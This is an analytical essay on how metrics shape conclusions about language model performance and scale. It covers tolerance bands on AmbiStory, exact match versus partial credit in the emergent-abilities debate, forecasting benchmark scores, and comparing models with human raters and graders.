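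Comparing scores across papers isn't safe for every model. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of 0.740 and an accuracy of 79.0 percent in Gehring and Roth's study, but only 0.642 and 66.7 percent in the tests by Sumanathilaka and colleagues. It was 3.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o in the first study and 12.5 points less accurate in the second. Gehring and Roth used the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3, while the later paper doesn't name a release, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

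That can't be the whole explanation. In the later paper, DeepSeek scored 79.2 percent on the development items, about a point behind GPT-4o, but it scored 12.5 points lower on the test items, while GPT-4o scored 1.2 points lower. The two sets contain different ambiguous words, which might have been easier for one model than the other, but a gap this large could also come from a technical problem. A scaling claim that relied on this one result would be fragile.

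### Small models trained on the ratings

Training can matter as much as size, and scoring by the one-standard-deviation band can make a trained small model look closer to a large one than scoring by correlation, which measures how well a model orders the items. The best 4-billion-parameter model that Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained, a version of Qwen, had an accuracy of 63.1 percent and a correlation of 0.491. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without training on AmbiStory, had 64.7 percent and 0.674.

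In the paper's test results, Qwen outperformed Google's Gemma, a model of the same size, in three of the five versions, although the paper says it did so in all experiments. Gemma was ahead before training, by about 10 points of accuracy and 0.2 in correlation, and again under both metrics when both models learned to imitate a single rater. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ by more than many pairs that differ in size, so comparing one small model with one large one may not reveal a real trend.

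Some even smaller models did well after training. In *ConTexT at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Faisal, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa-XLarge, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and reached 78 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.70. Its accuracy was higher than GPT-5.2's in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but its correlation was slightly lower. In *Rating Plausibility of Word Senses in Ambiguous Sentences Using Multi-Architecture Analysis*, Jain, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.718 for the smaller DeBERTa-v3-Large, practically the same as GPT-5.2's. Their abstract gives no within-SD accuracy, so this comparison covers only the order of the items.

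The training method makes a large difference, since Wu and colleagues got a correlation of only 0.492 from another DeBERTa-large model. Faisal and colleagues found that learning the whole distribution of human ratings worked better than predicting a single score. But Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, got their best results by training directly on the human mean and found that modelling individual raters was less suitable. The official metrics compare one number with the mean, so learning the rest of the distribution may do little to improve a model's score.

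Wu and colleagues also trained two sizes of ELECTRA, an older model from Google, with 335 million and 110 million parameters. On the development data, the larger model's correlation was 0.153 higher and its accuracy 4.6 points higher. On the test data, these leads were only 0.045 and 1.4 points, about a third as large. The two models also had somewhat different training, so size isn't the only possible cause.

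The most consistent disagreement between the metrics in that study is between two models of broadly similar size, so it has little to do with scale. DeBERTa-large was more accurate than the larger ELECTRA on both datasets, by 4.8 and 3.7 points. But its correlation was lower on both, by 0.057 and 0.035, even though its training penalized putting pairs of items in the wrong order. If one of the models had been much larger, the same numbers would have looked like evidence that the effect of scale depends on the metric.

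### Strict and lenient marking of right answers

For questions with a right answer, researchers have compared strict and lenient marking directly. Tong and colleagues scored answers on WirelessBench, the wireless engineering benchmark, by near-exact match and by tiered credit. In the table, CoT-SC asks GPT-4o each question five times and takes the most common answer, and AFlow automatically searches for a good sequence of steps. The reference system can run calculations, convert units and look up radio conditions.

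| System | Near-exact match | Tiered credit | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 68.0% | 16.2 |
| CoT-SC | 53.1% | 69.5% | 16.3 |
| ADAS | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 |
| AFlow | 66.6% | 73.3% | 6.7 |
| Reference system | 79.1% | 84.6% | 5.6 |

The reference system leads GPT-4o by 27.2 points under near-exact match and by 16.6 under tiered credit. It does its arithmetic with software, so its correct answers are usually exact, while GPT-4o often gets close to the right number. More than a third of the reference system's lead under near-exact match therefore depends on counting small numerical errors as failures.

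Tong and colleagues attributed 31 percent of GPT-4o's errors to wrong formulas, 28 percent to breaks in the reasoning, 23 percent to confused units or magnitudes and 18 percent to arithmetic. The unit errors get no credit under either strict or lenient marking.

The systems differ mainly in their tools and procedures, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of model size. It is also uneven, because the same team built the benchmark and the reference system, and because some questions depend on radio conditions that GPT-4o cannot look up. Tong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but neither affects the finding that a change of marking rule can shrink a large gap without reversing it.

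By contrast, Xie and colleagues found a wider gap when they relaxed the tolerance on the chemistry benchmark QCBench. The ranking of the 24 models largely held, but the gaps between them changed, as the approximate scores of three models show.

| Model | Strictest tolerance | Most lenient tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 43% |

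From the strictest tolerance to the most lenient, Grok-3's lead over Llama grows from 21 to 25 points, while its lead over Gemini shrinks from 5 points to 2. Measured as a ratio, however, Grok-3's lead over Llama also shrinks, from 2.2 times Llama's score to 1.6 times.

A random number is very unlikely to land near the answer to a chemistry problem, so guessing does not shrink the differences between models here as it does on AmbiStory. The gap between stronger and weaker models can widen if the stronger ones have more near misses, or narrow if they have fewer, as in WirelessBench.

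QCBench also includes pairs of models from the same developer, which allow a rough check on whether a conclusion about size changes with the marking rule. Xie and colleagues marked the answers both with a numerical rule that allows for rounding and with xVerify, the small marking model that is supposed to be stricter. The table gives the average scores.

| Smaller and larger model | Numerical rule | Gain | xVerify | Gain |
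|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 and 235 billion | 27.9%, 31.8% | 3.9 | 29.0%, 31.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-oss, 20 and 120 billion | 38.3%, 40.1% | 1.8 | 41.8%, 41.9% | 0.1 |
| Llama, 70 and 405 billion | 20.2%, 18.8% | −1.4 | 17.5%, 17.8% | 0.3 |

Xie and colleagues' conclusion that more parameters do not necessarily improve performance holds under both scoring rules. Each larger model has roughly six or seven times as many parameters as its smaller counterpart, but no gain reaches four points. The two Llama models swap order between the rules, but the differences of 1.4 and 0.3 points are well within the reported margins of error, so neither rule ranks them reliably.

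These pairs are better evidence about scoring than about scale, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama is a later version than the 405-billion one, and the larger Qwen3 model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one word, while the smaller model uses 32 billion. A fairer test of size might have found a larger benefit, but I see no sign that choosing one of these two rules over the other would have hidden it.

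The top-ranked model depends more on the scoring rule than the conclusion about size does. OpenAI's o3 leads under the numerical rule, with 46.8 percent against 43.3 for xAI's Grok-4, but Grok-4 leads under xVerify, with 46.1 percent against 45.7. The lead under xVerify is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

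## Telling a jump in ability from an effect of strict scoring

The best-known dispute about metrics and scale concerns tasks with a right answer, such as arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against model size, the line stays near the level of random guessing and then rises suddenly, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

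Several of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM clearly did.

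If abilities really appear suddenly, developers can't tell from small models what a larger one will be able to do, including anything dangerous. The alternative is that the models improved gradually and strict scoring made the improvement look sudden.

Wei and colleagues considered whether strict scoring could explain the jumps they reported. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near the guessing level. But Wei and colleagues thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

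### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explains most of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the right answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is

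p × p × … × p = p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The table gives both for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability that a token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the model makes two fewer errors per answer, but exact match rises by less than three points. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model makes only 0.9 fewer errors, but exact match rises from 35 to 90 percent. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think that almost all the progress came at the end.

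A small test makes the jump look sharper. With p at 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss, which is the average surprisal of the right tokens, falls smoothly as (N/c)^α. Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since p is the exponential of minus the loss, exact match is

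exp(−L(N/c)^α)

This formula changes smoothly, but if L is large, the curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply on the usual plot, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model's size. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors on different tokens aren't independent.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick an option. Its answer is marked right if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from wrong to right. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The same change would only improve it from 0.52 to 0.48.

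### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, performance improved steadily with size.

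They also generated more test questions. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. This is strong evidence that the small models had some ability at these two tasks, though four models are few for judging how smooth a curve is.

For their second test, they surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. They looked for possible jumps with an automatic measure that compares the full range of a model family's scores with the typical step from one model to the next. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

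The 92 percent is less informative than it looks, because a metric that most tasks use would appear in most of the claimed jumps even if it didn't cause them. A comparison with how often BIG-Bench uses each metric would have been more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They used the Brier score to rescore tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

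For the third test, they tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly with size. When they counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a fixed threshold, the success rate jumped as the networks grew. They got a similar effect with networks that recognised handwritten characters, by scoring a group of images as correct only if the network classified every image in it correctly.

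The threshold in the photograph experiment is a tolerance band, so bands can produce apparent jumps too. If most of a model family's wrong answers fall just outside the band, a small improvement in every answer can move many of them inside at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that emergent abilities are impossible. They claimed only that the reported ones may be products of the analysis.

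### Whether the exact answer is what matters

In a reply, Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that some jumps disappear under a softer metric but argued that exact match is often the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would say little about whether the model can add. (This objection is weaker for plausibility ratings, where 4 is a reasonable answer if the human mean is 3.4.)

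Wei's more important point was that a smooth metric is valuable if it lets researchers forecast a larger model's exact-match score. Finding one after the larger model has been tested doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that such forecasts worked. Some tasks also still showed jumps under softer scoring. For example, even the loss had a sharp bend on the task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

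The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks are like this because a model has to get every step right.

The post adds that we may not know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it, so a forecaster may know p but not L. If p is 0.9, a model completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time and a fifty-step task 0.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps the task has can't tell whether the model is close to succeeding.

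I think both sides are largely right, because they answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a sudden rise in the score need not mean a sudden change in the model. Wei and Windows on Theory address whether we can predict changes in what people can use the model for, and a gradual improvement in p doesn't guarantee that we can.

### Jumps that remain under softer metrics

Later experiments found cases that p^L does not explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, all three of their main models scored no better than guessing until their loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. The same happened on GSM8K, a set of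 school mathematics problems. On MMLU, the turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the models gave to the correct option.

The Brier score did improve before the turning point, but Du and colleagues showed that this can happen without any learning about the questions. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model does better than chance, so a model can improve its Brier score considerably just by spreading its probability more evenly. This weakens the LaMDA test, since a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't by itself show that the smaller models were learning the task.

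Chance during training can also produce a jump. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers. They changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the models on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size.

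A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a jump that another set of seeds would not produce. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict scoring did not cause them.

They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layer of Alibaba's 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 in 80 different ways and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some of the resulting models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level every time. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to give a valid answer. It's unclear how often such splits occur in the largest models, because training one many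 times would be extremely expensive.

### Predicting benchmark scores from scale

Wei's challenge was to predict a large model's score from the scores of small models, and researchers have since made considerable progress. An early attempt, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), used results from 36 models. Its extrapolations to models with ten times as much training compute had an average error of about six percentage points for overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU. Single tasks were harder to predict, especially multiple-choice ones, and forecasts worked poorly if the small models still scored near chance.

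Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

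On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of questions. After the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

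*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The trend on one test of common sense was irregular in one study and regular in another, although both used several of the same training datasets.

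Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the following formula to each of twelve popular benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. When they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, the average error was 2.0 points. Three of the benchmarks used exact match, with errors of 1.7, 2.6 and 5.6 points.

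The formula has the same form as the one Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived from p^L, with compute in place of parameters. Its success shows that a steep exact-match curve can be predictable. That doesn't mean token errors are independent, because Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula for its fit to the data, and it also worked for multiple-choice tests.

Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with one recipe and chose well-known benchmarks. They also left out any result within five points of the guessing level when fitting the formula, so their method can't forecast a jump from models that show no sign of the ability yet.

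van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed that harder case. They kept the same questions and marking rule but made the questions easier by revealing part of a worked solution. On GSM8K, models from one family had scored close to zero without help until they reached about 10^22 training operations. When the researchers showed a random half of the words in each solution, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent.

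Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. This let van Adrichem and colleagues fit one curve to all the results. Leaving out its adjustable upper and lower limits, the curve is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is now the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. In their most successful version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. Using models with at most 10^20 training operations, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low.

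Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 to 4.3 points. The method is the best answer so far to Wei's challenge because it uses models that were almost always wrong to forecast exact-match scores. The result also suggests that small models can differ in ability even when their GSM8K scores are flat. But the method needs worked solutions, which may not exist for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

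Giving a weak model several attempts is another way to get a useful score from it. Pass-at-k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts at a problem has a 63 percent chance of solving it in 100 independent attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of attempts affects how reliable the forecasts are.

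In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that every task follows the same type of curve. They trained a neural network to predict a model's scores from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve.

A forecast for one carefully trained family may still not apply to other models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can have very different scores, so it estimates the score attainable with a given amount of compute. Badly trained small models may also cause some irregular trends. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible trend in the loss when they tried four training settings at each model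 size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. In their summary of the field, well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in scaling but don't eliminate it.

### Why a band around the human mean is a different problem

Edit distance and a tolerance band are both more lenient than exact match, but they measure different kinds of error. If the right answer is 4,321, the answers 4,322 and 9,321 each have one wrong digit, so their edit distance is the same. A band of ten either side would accept 4,322 but reject 9,321, which is 5,000 too high.

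The p^L explanation also doesn't apply to whole-number ratings on AmbiStory. Each answer is a single digit, so L is 1 and exact-match accuracy equals p. If exact match jumped with model size, answer length could not be the reason.

Replacing exact match with partial credit changes how steep the curve is and where it seems to start, but larger models still look better. Both metrics improve when per-token accuracy p rises, because the exact-match rate p^L goes up and the expected number of token errors L(1 − p) goes down. Scoring answers by whether they fall within one standard deviation of the human mean can also reverse the trend if the models' error curves cross.

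This guarantee for partial credit depends on the independence assumption. Suppose one model gets every token right in half of its ten-token answers and every token wrong in the other half, while another model gets exactly one token wrong in every answer. The first has 50 percent exact matches and averages five errors per answer, and the second has no exact matches and averages one error. Switching from exact match to partial credit would reverse their ranking. In the GPT-3 experiments, though, larger models improved on both measures, so the dispute was about how suddenly they improved.

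If exact-match accuracy equals p^L, where p is per-token accuracy and L is the answer's length in tokens, an evaluator can convert one score into the other. An exact-match score of 35 percent on ten-token answers implies that p is about 0.9 and that the model makes about one error per answer. A score based on a band can't be converted this way. If 85 percent of a model's answers are within one point of the reference, its exact-match score could be anywhere from 0 to 85 percent, and the evaluator has to check the individual answers to find it.

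## Comparing a model's score with people's scores

A human score helps readers judge whether a model's score of 80 percent is good or poor. On a benchmark of opinions, though, people don't necessarily score well, because the band within one standard deviation of the human mean often excludes answers that human raters gave.

### What a typical person would score

A system that always gave the exact human mean would score 100 percent under the one-SD rule, because its distance from the mean would always be zero. To find out what one person would score, suppose that people's ratings of an item follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a randomly chosen person's rating is within one SD of the mean is

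Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.68

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A typical person would therefore score about 68 percent, however much people disagree.

This assumes that the evaluator knows μ. In practice, the evaluator estimates it from about five ratings, including one from the person being scored. Including that rating pulls the mean towards it and, with five raters, shortens the distance between them by a fifth. For the ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the person who answered 5 is 1.6 points from the mean of all five but 2 points from the mean of the other four. Leave-one-out scoring avoids this by scoring each person against the mean of the others.

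The mean of four ratings also varies by chance, with a variance of σ²/4. The difference between one person's rating and that mean has a variance of σ² + σ²/4, or 1.25σ², so its SD is about 1.12σ. The chance that the difference is at most σ is

Φ(1/1.12) − Φ(−1/1.12) = 0.63

(If the evaluator also has to estimate σ from the same four ratings, the figure falls to about 56 percent, because some bands come out much too narrow.)

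AmbiStory's minimum width of one point raises these scores on items where people mostly agree.

| True SD of the item | One person against the true mean | One person against the mean of four others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 or more | 68% | 63% |

Slightly more than half of the test items have a measured SD below 1, so a typical rater on AmbiStory probably scores in the seventies. This estimate is rough because real ratings are whole numbers and cluster at the ends of the scale.

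The dataset's Krippendorff's alpha allows a similar estimate for correlation. An alpha of 0.506 means that about 51 percent of the variance in ratings comes from differences between items and 49 percent from differences between people rating the same item. One person's expected correlation with the mean of four others is then

0.506 / √(0.506 + 0.494/4) = 0.64

This is an ordinary correlation, but the rank correlation should be similar.

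### AmbiStory's human upper bound

Gehring and Roth report much higher human scores, 0.892 for within-SD accuracy and 0.834 for rank correlation. They split their raters into 130 groups, each of which rated 30 items. They scored each rater against the others in the group, then averaged the highest score from each group.

Some of the best raters must have had a good sense of what other people would think, but some were lucky. Suppose that five raters are equally good and each has a 75 percent chance of giving a rating within the band on any item. Over 30 items, their scores would vary by chance with an SD of about 8 points, and the best of five scores is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean. The top score would therefore average about 84 percent, nine points above the raters' true accuracy.

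Gehring and Roth call their figure a "human upper bound". That is reasonable for individuals, since few people could keep up such a score over hundreds of items, but it doesn't limit a system that predicts averages. A system that always predicted the population's true average opinion would be within σ of a five-person mean about 97 percent of the time. Its correlation with those means would be about 0.91, the square root of 0.506 / (0.506 + 0.494/5). It would fall short of a perfect score only because the mean of five raters doesn't exactly match the population's.

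In some studies, the ceiling does limit how high a model can score. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to come across. They scored nine language models by how often each preferred the same sentence as an individual participant. If eight out of ten people choose the first sentence, a model that gives one answer can match at most 80 percent of them.

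Golan and colleagues call this limit the noise ceiling and give it a lower and an upper bound. They get the lower bound by predicting each person's choice from the others' choices. The upper bound is the best score an ideal model could get. The two can be far apart when people are evenly split. If five of ten people choose one sentence and five choose the other, a fixed answer matches half of them, but the person left out always disagrees with the majority of the other nine, so the lower bound is zero.

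This reverses AmbiStory's procedure by scoring the group's answer against each individual's, rather than each individual's answer against the group's. A model can score above the lower bound, but a score above the upper bound would indicate a mistake in the analysis. When Golan and colleagues took people's confidence into account, all nine models scored significantly below even the lower bound.

### Averages of models that pass the bound

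On AmbiStory, at least two systems have scored above the human upper bound. The table gives their results on the test data, along with the results of two systems that scored below it.

| System | Within-SD accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Islam and Erana's official entry (six models) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Human upper bound | 0.892 | 0.834 |
| Islam and Erana's later average (ten models) | 0.92 | 0.85 |
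| SRCB, the winning team | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The accuracy leads of about three and four points are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test items. The leads in correlation are smaller and less certain. Islam and Erana added the last four models after the organisers had released the test answers, which would normally be suspicious, but they took a plain average, with no weights to adjust, and it did about as well on the development data.

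An average of several models' predictions can score well even when the individual models don't. The three weak models whose average matched Islam and Erana's best single model were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. Alone, they had combined scores between 0.54 and 0.72 on the development data, depending on the model and prompt.

Averaging helps because models miss in different directions. For any set of answers to one item,

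squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the answers

Suppose the human mean is 3.4 and three models answer 2, 4 and 5. Only the 4 is within one point of the human mean. The average of the three answers is 3.67, which is closer to the human mean than any single answer. The squared error of that average is 0.07, which equals the models' average squared error (1.63) minus the variance of their answers (1.56).

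The benefit shrinks as models make more similar mistakes. If k models have the same error variance s², no overall bias, and a correlation of r between their errors, the error variance of their average is

s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

A single model with an error SD of 0.75 would score 82 percent with a one-point band. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten such models would reduce the error SD to 0.56 and raise the score to 93 percent. Islam and Erana found about the same gain, although they didn't measure the correlation. Averaging more models would add little, because even an unlimited number would score only 94 percent.

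People's answers improve in the same way when averaged. The next table applies the normal model to groups of people, with each group's average answer scored against the mean of four other people.

| Whose average | Item with an SD of 1 or more | Item with an SD of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 63% | 77% |
| Five people | 86% | 95% |
| Ten people | 91% | 98% |
| The whole population | 95% | 99% |

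The fairest human comparison for an average of ten models is therefore an average of several people. The variance figures behind the correlation estimate can also be used to estimate roughly how many people it would take to match the models' score. The average of six people would have an expected correlation of about 0.85 with the mean of five other raters, and the average of seven about 0.86. By this estimate, the average of Islam and Erana's ten models ranks the meanings about as well as the average of six people, and the winning system about as well as the average of seven.

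### What "human-level" means for a rating task

Islam and Erana call their system "Human-Level" in their paper's title but don't report a human score. Gehring and Roth's bound supports the description in one sense, because the ten-model average was closer to the group's opinion than the best individual raters usually were.

The system's score doesn't show that it understands the stories better than a person does. Someone who answers 5 when the others average 3.4 may have understood the story but found one meaning more natural. The system also doesn't answer the way people do. About half of the human ratings are 1 or 5, but an average of thirty ratings (ten models with three prompts each) can be 1 or 5 only if all thirty agree.

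*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) defines the "average" human as a randomly chosen rater, a much lower standard than the best rater in a group. It also distinguishes agreement with people's combined labels from accuracy, which is agreement with an unobserved true label. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being right. Their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that copied the majority would have perfect agreement but about 90 percent accuracy, and a model that was always right would have about 90 percent agreement. AmbiStory has no such true label, so a high score on it can only be evidence of agreement.

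When labels are uncertain, models can also outscore people for reasons that have little to do with ability. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that low certainty pulls everyone's expected accuracy towards the same low level. With a certainty of 0.6 and 100 items, a score has a 97 percent chance of falling between 50 and 70 percent, so a model or a person could easily score higher by luck. In the paper's experiments, models outperformed people on uncertain items even though they were quite weak compared with people on certain ones. The paper also cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67 percent and people 57 percent on F1, a common measure of classification quality.

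Another SemEval competition, on judging which stories are similar, had a comparable result. According to *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a team called COGNAC (a name Islam and Erana also used) had people relabel 39 sample items and found that language models agreed with the official labels more than these people did. The people also agreed little with each other (alpha was about 0.3), and 39 items are too few for a reliable ranking.

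On AmbiStory, disagreement among raters lowers an individual's expected accuracy much more than that of a system that predicts the population's mean rating exactly. As the standard deviation of an item's ratings rises from 0.5 to 1, the individual's expected accuracy falls from 93 to 63 percent, while the system's falls only from nearly 100 to about 97 percent. Adding more ambiguous stories would therefore make the same system appear to outperform people by a wider margin.

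### When surpassing people looks like a decline

A band around people's total scores creates a different problem. Suppose people's scores on a test with right answers have a mean of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, and an evaluator calls scores from 60 to 80 percent "within the human range". Suppose also that five models of increasing size take the test.

| Model | Score | Distance from the human mean, in SDs | Within the human range |
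|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 55% | −1.5 | no |
| 2 | 64% | −0.6 | yes |
| 3 | 73% | +0.3 | yes |
| 4 | 84% | +1.4 | no |
| 5 (largest) | 93% | +2.3 | no |

Scores improve with each increase in model size, but only the second and third models are in the band. The largest model scores above the band, higher than about 99 percent of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. A reader who saw only the last column could conclude that this family's abilities peaked at a medium size and then declined.

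A plot of the absolute distance from the human mean would be just as misleading. As the models get larger, that distance falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and then rises to 2.3, so the largest model ranks worst of the five.

The largest model really is the worst for some purposes. A psychologist who wants simulated participants for a pilot study needs a model that gets about 70 percent of the questions right, and preferably gets the same questions wrong as people do. But a company that wants correct answers needs the largest model, so it is a mistake to use a measure of similarity to people as a measure of ability.

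The width of a score-level band also depends on the length of the test. Suppose people's underlying ability has an SD of 9 points. On a test of 100 questions, luck adds little, and the SD of their scores is about 10. On a test of ten questions, luck raises it to about 17, and the human range widens to between 53 and 87 percent. The models that scored 55 and 84 would then count as within the human range only because the test was shorter.

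### AI graders compared with human graders

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a band of this kind to compare 54 language models with people at grading answers. The Nvidia team collected 1,994 answers that AI systems had given to questions about documents. Three human experts and the models each compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

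A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average grades, and 36 did. Correlation can hide a constant bias, so Han and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90 percent of answers and would be expected to agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.8. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.801.

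Han and colleagues then calculated a z-score for each model by subtracting the experts' agreement with one another from the model's average agreement with the experts, then dividing by the SD of the experts' agreement. They called a model "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 scored below −1. "Super-consistent" here means that a model agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another, not that it gives the same grade twice.

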